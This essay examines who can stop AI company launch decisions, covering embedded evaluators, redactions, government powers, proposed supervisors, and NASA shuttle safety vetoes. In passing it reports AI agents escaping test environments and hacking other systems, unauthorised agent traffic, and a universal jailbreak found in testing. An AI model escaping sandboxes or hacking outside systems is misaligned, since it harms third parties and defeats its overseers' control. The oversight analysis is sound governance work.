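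Taylor has a point, since a committee can supervise safety research without doing any. But someone still has to read the test results and notice what is missing, and a part-time director is unlikely to do that as well as a full-time analyst. The foundation can fix this without Altman's permission. The company must give the foundation the staff, research access and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final word if the two disagree. If the SSC has no analysts of its own, the board could give it some.

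Anthropic's trustees also depend on management for information, because executives write the risk reports and give the briefings. Written criticism by staff and reviews by outsiders reduce this dependence, but only for dangers that someone has put in a report.

### What a stock market listing would change

Both companies plan to sell shares to the public. By 17 November 2026, Anthropic had filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which shows that its registration had not yet taken effect. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to follow in 2027 or sooner.

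Outside investors would have little formal power to push for faster releases, though this is the usual fear. The public's shares in Anthropic can never carry more than 49.9% of the general votes, and Anthropic tells buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. At OpenAI, new investors could not elect directors without the foundation's approval, apart from the exception for acquisitions. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the SSC's contract will survive a listing. The request is reasonable because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor a plan for the new share structure.

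At Anthropic, the listing moves power towards the founders rather than the public. Investors currently elect Razavi. After the listing, the founders' share will decide every seat that the Trust does not fill. The board will lose a director who answers to investors seeking a return, but also one of the few who owes nothing to the founders or the Trust. If the board were split, such a director could have cast the deciding vote against Amodei.

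KSL quotes Anthropic's defence that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be more cautious than the average shareholder, but the defence holds only if the threat to the mission comes from outside. It doesn't help a safety team whose dispute is with a founder.

Investors without votes can still apply pressure. After a listing, employees will be able to see every day what their shares are worth, and a month's delay to an important model could cost each of them a lot of money. At OpenAI in 2023, a planned share sale gave staff a reason to want their chief executive back. A listing makes that kind of financial interest permanent. It also helps dissenters, who could eventually sell their shares on the open market without needing permission from the company they had criticised.

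A listing would also make lawsuits over a PBC's mission easier to bring. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, the stake that Anthropic's stockholders must hold to sue would fall from $30 billion to $2 million. A small group of investors could then sue if they thought Amodei had released a dangerous model or been too careful, though neither case would be easy to win.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, worries, conversely, that guardians of a mission can be too strong. He told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do whatever it wanted to its owner, Unilever, and that its members "couldn't easily be removed", an arrangement he called "ill-considered". The same criticism could apply to trustees who choose their own successors and can change most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If they misjudged a danger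 and blocked a useful model for a year, ordinary shareholders could not vote them out.

Anthropic expects the Trust to outlast the people it now supervises. The founders hold half the votes and share control of the board with the Trust, but they lose their share once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share ends, the Trust will no longer have to share control with them, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. The Trust will be in a stronger position against a future chief executive who did not found the company than it is while Amodei is still there.

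## Can anyone outside the company stop a decision?

Only governments can stop a company's decision from outside, and most of their powers apply only after the chief executive has decided. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Outside evaluators now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and can publish what they find, but neither company has announced giving them a veto.

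### What METR can see at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools.

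This access lets METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. For a review published in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close that guess was to two.

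Donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them. Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will test its newest models and their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

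### Publishing with redactions

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove information from them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out details that could speed up other developers.

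METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These rights make it hard for Anthropic to hide a warning, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. The November assessment was about the speed of Anthropic's research, which competitors would particularly like to know.

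### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to check its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

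The agreed scope could limit the assessors more than the redactions do. An assessor studying how OpenAI monitors its agents may never hear that another team has objected to a launch. An assessor can refuse a request for a delay, but one who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. Two weeks can be enough for a launch to go ahead before the warning appears.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees speaking frankly to them. Tomek Korbak attributed his dismissal from OpenAI to how he had communicated with METR. Whether or not that was the reason, other OpenAI employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something that management hasn't approved.

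### When the evaluators disagree

METR's disagreements with Anthropic have so far led to published criticism and revised documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In the second, METR anticipated that Anthropic would change the report. METR seems to have influenced Anthropic's documents but may not have affected its actions.

METR went further in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date. Because it considered the risk low, METR had no reason to want the models stopped, so the case doesn't show what would happen if it did.

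The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, came closer when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word. AISI couldn't make OpenAI wait for a second test.

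In the invented Friday launch, an embedded evaluator might read the safety team's hacking report on Monday and urge the chief executive to delay the launch. If the chief executive refused, the evaluator could write a public report, which the company could review for confidential information. The company would probably release the model before that report was published.

### What governments can reach

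Under California's SB 53, a company doesn't need anyone's permission to launch a model. If it breaks its own published framework, the state can seek a fine afterwards of up to $1 million per violation. But a violation may be hard to prove if the framework doesn't define how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 18% on their criteria for a good framework, and all the companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

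The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53.

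Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for them to allocate responsibility for managing severe risks, which a company could presumably do by writing down that its chief executive decides.

Europe's powers are limited because the Act doesn't make companies wait for approval before a release, and a restriction on the European market doesn't stop an American company from using the model at home. TNW reported in October that some lawyers also argue the Act's research exemption covers internal testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.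 Those investigations could soon test the lawyers' argument.

The US government has gone furthest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both this and a June executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and companies will find such requests hard to refuse after seeing a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks.

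California acted even later, suing OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's central allegation, that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The suit cannot undo the attack, but it could bring out internal documents about who knew what, as New Mexico's case against Meta did. The OpenAI documents might show who accepted the staff's advice in June that stopping the cybersecurity test was not required.

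| Outsider | What it can see | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what an employee sees | Publish, subject to redaction | Before or after the decision |
| OpenAI's four assessors | What the agreed scope covers | Publish, subject to redaction and requested delays | Before or after |
| California, under SB 53 | Published frameworks and required reports | Seek fines | After |
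| European Commission | Models it evaluates | Restrict sale in the EU, fine | Mostly after |
| US government | Models that companies share early | Force withdrawal through export controls | After, in June 2026; requests can come before |
| California, in court | Evidence from the lawsuit | Ask a judge for remedies | After |

The company's safety staff have none of these powers. Whistleblower law protects some staff if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but the authorities can decide not to act.

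### A supervisor who can say stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give an outsider the power to stop a company's decision. They argue that an evaluator who works inside the company and has the right to publish is still only an auditor. Their main model is a bank supervisor, which has independent funding and can give orders. Their proposal has three parts.

First, each consequential decision would have a named owner. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The public would learn who owned the decision and whether anyone had challenged it, but only the supervisor would learn the challengers' names, so that a junior tester could object more safely.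 Had this record existed in April 2025, the public would know who approved that month's GPT-4o update over the testers' doubts.

The second part is a supervisor inside each company who could halt any action on a short, published list. The list might include starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). A concern would go to a named senior executive, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the company couldn't dismiss them. In the Friday example, the supervisor could halt the launch if the model was above the set level of ability.

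Third, companies would publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each model and outsiders need 90 days to check it. If the company starts each model as soon as it finishes the last, the next model will be ready 30 days before the outsiders finish checking the previous one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They don't think checking must always be faster than building, so they want each company to state beforehand which checks it must finish before its next step.

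For now, the paper asks companies only for publication, because a company can do that alone. The supervisor's power to stop a decision would come later, by contract, and would take effect only once enough companies had signed. If it took effect sooner, it would hold back only the most careful companies. The paper admits that a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract, and that lasting oversight will need a law. It also concedes that governance theory doesn't prove the proposed measures would work.

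### The law Amodei proposed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies. The legislation would let the government block risky training. It would also require a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

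This plan would bind companies that refuse to sign anything, including ones whose chief executives think their safety staff are too cautious. It would also apply before the decision, unlike a fine or a lawsuit. Amodei would limit his own power as well as his rivals', which makes the proposal more credible than a promise to be careful.

The two plans differ most on when the wait ends. A fixed wait is simple to enforce, but it can end before anyone understands the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would end the wait when the agreed checks are complete, which makes more sense but gives companies a reason to argue about what counts as complete. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic, but they recognised its wider significance only after an audit in July. A 60-day wait might barely have covered those roughly two months.

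### Could the companies capture their supervisor?

A company captures its supervisor when the supervisor starts to serve the company's interests. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

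METR's record is better than this suggests, since it publicly contradicted Anthropic three weeks after getting its desks. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Accenture has reason to be tactful because its client pays it, and also because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

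*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra has a stake in the answer because she helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, but her reasoning is sound. However, this check works only to the extent that companies allow the evidence to be published. Six weeks after her essay appeared, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most useful.

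Rosenbacke and colleagues would rely more on rules about people and money. Companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and have to wait before taking a job at a company they had supervised. These rules would remove the most direct forms of pressure, but experts would still be scarce, and many of them have worked for an AI company or will.

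Amodei's law raises the same worry, because companies may shape the law itself. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, a problem that Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan. These objections are reasons to spare small developers and to keep companies from writing the rules, but they don't justify letting the chief executives of the largest companies decide alone.

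Independent overseers are also of little use if they lack competence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A government official who could block a training run but couldn't judge the risk would have to rely on the company's account of it.

### Would secrets leak?

A supervisor who sees inside several companies is an attractive target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

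METR responds by limiting how many people know each secret. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The desks and equipment at Anthropic should also help, because evaluators can work there without taking the data away.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would make public that each decision record exists but leave the evidence with the supervisor. They accept that even this carries risks, because a hostile government could use a list of who holds which power to choose whom to pressure. Amodei's law would need similar precautions, because officials would be among the people who hold the secrets.

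Keeping an evaluator's evidence confidential is the best defence against leaks, but it weakens outside scrutiny, the best defence against capture, because outsiders can't judge an evaluator whose evidence they never see. A second independent team, bound by the same confidentiality, could check the first team's work. This would cost more and give more people access to the secrets, but the public wouldn't have to rely on one team's word.

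### A stop in political hands

A government that can stop dangerous models could also use that power to punish a company or favour its competitor. The June withdrawal shows how easily the US government can remove a model from the market, though it doesn't prove an improper motive. Outsiders have few ways to check. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework.

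Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the more detailed safeguards. The rules would state what evidence a stop requires and how long it may last. A supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it, and the company could appeal quickly. Supervisors would also record their decisions not to act. The rules would require every override to be published, with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

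Because the supervisor would work under a contract, a president could not simply order a stop. But the company could leave the contract, and a determined government could still use export controls. Amodei's plan would openly give the government the power to block, so protection against misuse of that power would depend on how narrowly Congress defined a risky training run and how quickly a court could review the order.

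The government already has the power it used in June, so rejecting both plans wouldn't keep politics out. A law with stated grounds, a time limit and an appeal would at least give a company something to cite when it thought an order was political. The law would also help safety staff if it required officials to answer serious warnings from inside a company.

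## Do independent safety vetoes work in other industries?

Safety vetoes can work, but the people who hold them need control over the rules and a budget that doesn't come from the launch team. The best evidence comes from official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles, where investigators had access to the kind of testimony and records that no outsider has for an AI company. It is harder to show that independence prevents accidents, because organisations that choose it tend to be careful in other ways too.

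### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger at 9:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the shuttle's booster rockets in sections and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. When a booster ignited, gas pressure pushed the first ring into the gap. The second ring was meant to hold if the first failed, but since 1982 NASA had officially treated the joint as having no backup, so a failure could kill the crew.

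The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest previous launch. After that flight, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found jet-black grease between them, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. He argued that colder rubber would seal even more slowly, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". The second ring was not a reliable backup after roughly the first 0.17 seconds.

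The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch from participants' testimony. At 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

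At that point Thiokol had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol gave up its near-veto and recommended launching. NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

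Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night it had tried to prove the opposite, but he said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Mason testified that NASA's criticism had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The commission's explanation is more convincing than Mason's, because the managers had no new test results and had only put a new emphasis on old ones.

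### The comparison nobody made

During the call, someone pointed out that hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F. The managers were comparing only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

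If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. Anyone on the call could have worked this out from existing records. But the engineers had only an afternoon to prepare, and when Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The right to object is much less useful without the time and staff to analyse the evidence. OpenAI's testers faced the same problem when they had a week to test GPT-4o.

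Mulloy had a reasonable point that 53°F was only the coldest launch temperature so far, not a tested limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA disputed that figure. But he believed nobody had qualified the motor below 40°F, and he couldn't understand how NASA could accept a launch in colder weather. The forecast was 26°F, so even someone who rejected the engineers' threshold had a good reason to wait.

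### What NASA's leaders were not told

Mulloy reported to Reinartz, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at NASA's headquarters. Reinartz's deputy suggested alerting Aldrich to Thiokol's concerns, but Reinartz decided not to. Shortly before midnight, he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas could prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that his level of management had resolved the O-ring issue and that the launch broke no written rule.

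Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had. He said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed leaders would have gone ahead.

Moore and Aldrich had missed earlier warnings too. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready, also had the power to waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row without their knowledge.

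Thiokol's managers heard their engineers' objection to launching Challenger and overrode it. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. But NASA's leaders, who had the final say, did not override the engineers, because the objection never reached them.

### A safety office that depended on the shuttle programme

The commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, and NASA created one in July 1986. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because foam from its fuel tank had made a hole in the wing during launch.

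The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's safety office never had the independence that the Rogers Commission intended after the 1986 Challenger accident. The office's head lacked direct authority over safety work, and the safety staff at NASA's centres got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. A programme could in effect decide how much safety work to pay for. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. One manager in Houston held safety roles for the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

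While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the area the foam had hit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. The safety staff in the key meetings said very little. Yet NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, which on paper was a stronger veto than any AI company has given its safety staff.

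### Control over exceptions

The investigators proposed an independent technical authority, a body of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's safety requirements. Only this body could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

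Unlike a general right to say no, this kind of veto applies only to exceptions. Managers can launch if they meet the requirements, but to get an exception they have to persuade someone who gains nothing from an earlier launch. NASA needed such a check. Of the 4,222 items on its list whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, 3,233 (77%) had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

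In August 2004 NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell as its Independent Technical Authority. He had briefed the Columbia investigators on the Navy's submarine safety programme. NASA also gave authority over particular systems and fields to senior engineers known as technical warrant holders. They did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from a central pool. If they disagreed with a manager about safety, either side could take the dispute to headquarters.

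The separate network didn't last long. By early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, was moving the authority back into NASA's ordinary engineering departments. He kept it outside the programme managers' chain of command, so those managers still couldn't change the safety requirements themselves. But the engineers holding the authority now worked in the departments that did the projects' technical work.

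New reporting lines had not fixed everything by August 2005, when seven of the 26 members of a panel monitoring the shuttle's return to flight complained of poor leadership and "persistent cultural symptoms", as Spaceflight Now reported. Most of the panel did not sign that criticism, so it shows serious doubts but not a consensus.

### Two votes against a launch

In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, formally voted against launching the shuttle Discovery. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) quotes O'Connor as saying "I was no go. Period." NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch anyway.

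They were worried about foam on the fuel tank again. According to computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break off. These would be much smaller than the 1.67-pound piece that hit Columbia, but in the worst case they could still cause catastrophic damage. NASA's engineers rated such damage as probable over about 100 flights. If "probable" meant a 50% chance, the risk was about 0.7% per flight, or 11% over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned.

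Griffin thought the rating was too severe. He also argued that the danger was to the shuttle, not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that both objectors considered the launch acceptable for this reason. They wrote on the official certificate that they were against the launch but did not object to proceeding. The rescue shuttle, though, would have had the same foam problem. Griffin was also under pressure to finish building the station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010.

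Discovery returned safely in July, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, because even on the engineers' pessimistic rating a single flight would very probably have been fine. The decision was still much better than the one in 1986, because Griffin attended the review, the objectors signed their no votes, and he publicly accepted the risk as his own. O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the top.

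The case also shows that the new system could force a programme manager to take a dispute to Griffin but couldn't stop Griffin himself. Harwood notes that an appeal would normally have gone to a higher review, but Griffin, who would have heard it, was already in the room.

We also can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether the technical authority prevented accidents. NASA had lost two shuttles in 114 flights. At that rate, there would be about a three in four chance of 17 more flights without a loss, even if the reform had achieved nothing.

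### Navy submarines and Air Force rockets

The Columbia investigators modelled their proposal on organisations with better safety records. One was the US Navy, which set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, two months after the Thresher sank in 1963. A programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement needs approval from both the organisation responsible for the requirement and a separate one that checks compliance.

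By 2003, Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many of the people who might resent a refusal. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if there are none, managers have to examine the decision critically themselves.

The investigators also studied the Aerospace Corporation, a non-commercial research centre that independently checks for the US Air Force whether rockets are ready to launch. They credited it with significantly reducing engineering errors, and reported that 2.9% of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

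The checks probably explain only part of this gap. The Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets, spent more on each launch, or waited longer when something looked wrong. A customer careful enough to pay for an independent check is likely to be careful in other ways. A fair test would compare similar rockets with and without the check, ideally assigned at random.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also chose its examples because they were successful. To find out how much independence matters, one would also need to know how many organisations suffered disasters despite having independent safety authorities. The shuttle cases are better evidence of cause because they show, step by step, how particular warnings failed to stop a launch.

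### Boeing and Credit Suisse

Commercial companies are in some ways a closer match for AI developers than the Navy. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent failure of independent checking. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. An outside inspector might also have missed the fault. But a manufacturer's employees who check its product for the regulator have the same conflict of interest as NASA's safety staff, and their employer also has customers waiting.

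Independence doesn't help if the overseer hesitates too long. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. It used many of them and expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that it needed better powers, so hesitation may not be the only reason it failed.

Regulators have good reason to hesitate before taking drastic action against a large bank, because doing so can start the panic they want to prevent. Someone whose only power is to ban an AI company's main product would face a similar problem. Smaller powers, such as ordering another week of tests or limiting a model to a few customers, would be easier to use early. Bank supervisors use their milder powers far more often than their strongest ones.

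### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could adopt most of the conditions for an effective veto without a new law. It could start by giving sole power to waive its safety framework's requirements to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. OpenAI's chief executive currently decides both whether to launch and whether the safeguards are adequate, much as Mulloy both managed the boosters and waived the constraint on them. Few AI companies' frameworks describe a senior risk officer who could decide on these waivers.

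Whoever holds this power should report to the directors, because Lund's reversal shows how weak a veto is when its holder works for people who want the launch. The directors could also set the safety team's budget, including its computing power, a year in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software that could endanger astronauts.

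The easiest change would be to inform the directors before a decision. Each senior reviewer could sign a go or a no-go, and the company could send every no-go to the directors before launch. On the Challenger call, Reinartz put his question to everyone at once, and silence counted as agreement. If NASA had required Boisjoly's signature, his objection would have been on paper. Anthropic already sends its directors the staff's criticism, but only after the executives have decided.

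Protection from dismissal has the least evidence to support it, because neither shuttle inquiry centered on a firing. Naval Reactors' long terms are consistent with its good record but don't explain it on their own. The case for protection rests more on common sense, because a chief executive who can dismiss the holder of a veto can usually get around the veto. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the chief executive for reappointment every year. Giving them fixed terms of several years, and letting only the board remove them, would be an easy improvement.

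### Where the comparison breaks down

A technical authority needs clear requirements to enforce. NASA could set a minimum temperature for an O-ring and check it on the morning of a launch. AI companies have no agreed way to measure whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a catastrophic risk, so an authority enforcing that phrase would mostly substitute its own judgement for the chief executive's. It could enforce simpler rules, such as a minimum number of days for testing or a ban on releasing a model with a known way around its safeguards.

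Competition is also much stronger in AI. The investigators described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure and the Aerospace Corporation as free of pressure over cost and schedule. Even if an AI company protects its safety staff's budget, a rival can still release a better model next week. That makes its position more like that of Thiokol, which was on a call with an important customer that wanted to launch the next morning.

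A shuttle launch also happens at a definite moment that everyone involved knows. But an AI model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so an AI company would need the same control over exceptions when it starts a large training run or gives a model internet access.

The people at risk also differ. Griffin could accept the danger to Discovery partly because NASA owned the shuttle and had a plan to rescue the crew. A chief executive who releases a dangerous AI model accepts a risk on behalf of people outside the company, most of whom don't know about it and have no rescue plan.

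## Should one person have the final say?

One person should be able to stop a dangerous model, and most of the arguments for giving one person the final say support this power. Releasing a model should require the agreement of several people, at least one of whom gains nothing from the launch, because a release exposes outsiders to risk.

### The case for a single decider

If a model causes a disaster, somebody should have to explain why the company released it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each major decision to have a named owner. A company can publish names however many people have to agree, even if naming an owner looks easiest when one person decides. OpenAI has a single decider, but it still hasn't named whoever approved Astra's release or ordered the August pause.

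An explanation is also worth little if nobody can act on it. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei took responsibility for three of them, including one about a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei's reply was unusually candid, but taking responsibility means more when somebody else can impose a consequence.

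Defenders of a single decider also argue that committees spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. This happened on the Challenger conference call, when nobody answered a question put to everyone at once. But a committee can address this by requiring an answer from each member. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn for a go or a no-go, and a single no-go holds the rocket, so an objector doesn't have to persuade the others.

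Speed is a better reason to let one person act alone. If a company's AI agents are breaking into somebody else's computers, nobody should have to wait for a board meeting to stop them. But a chief executive may be asleep or on a plane, so it is safer to let many people stop the agents. Toyota lets any worker halt the production line by pulling a cord, and forbids anyone to punish them for it. Stock exchanges set in advance how far prices must move before trading halts, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

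Some emergencies call for a quick release. A company may need to repair a faulty safeguard within hours, or get a new tool to defenders before criminals have something similar. The rules could let one person approve changes that only tighten protections. Letting one person release a new tool for defenders is harder to justify, because attackers might get it too.

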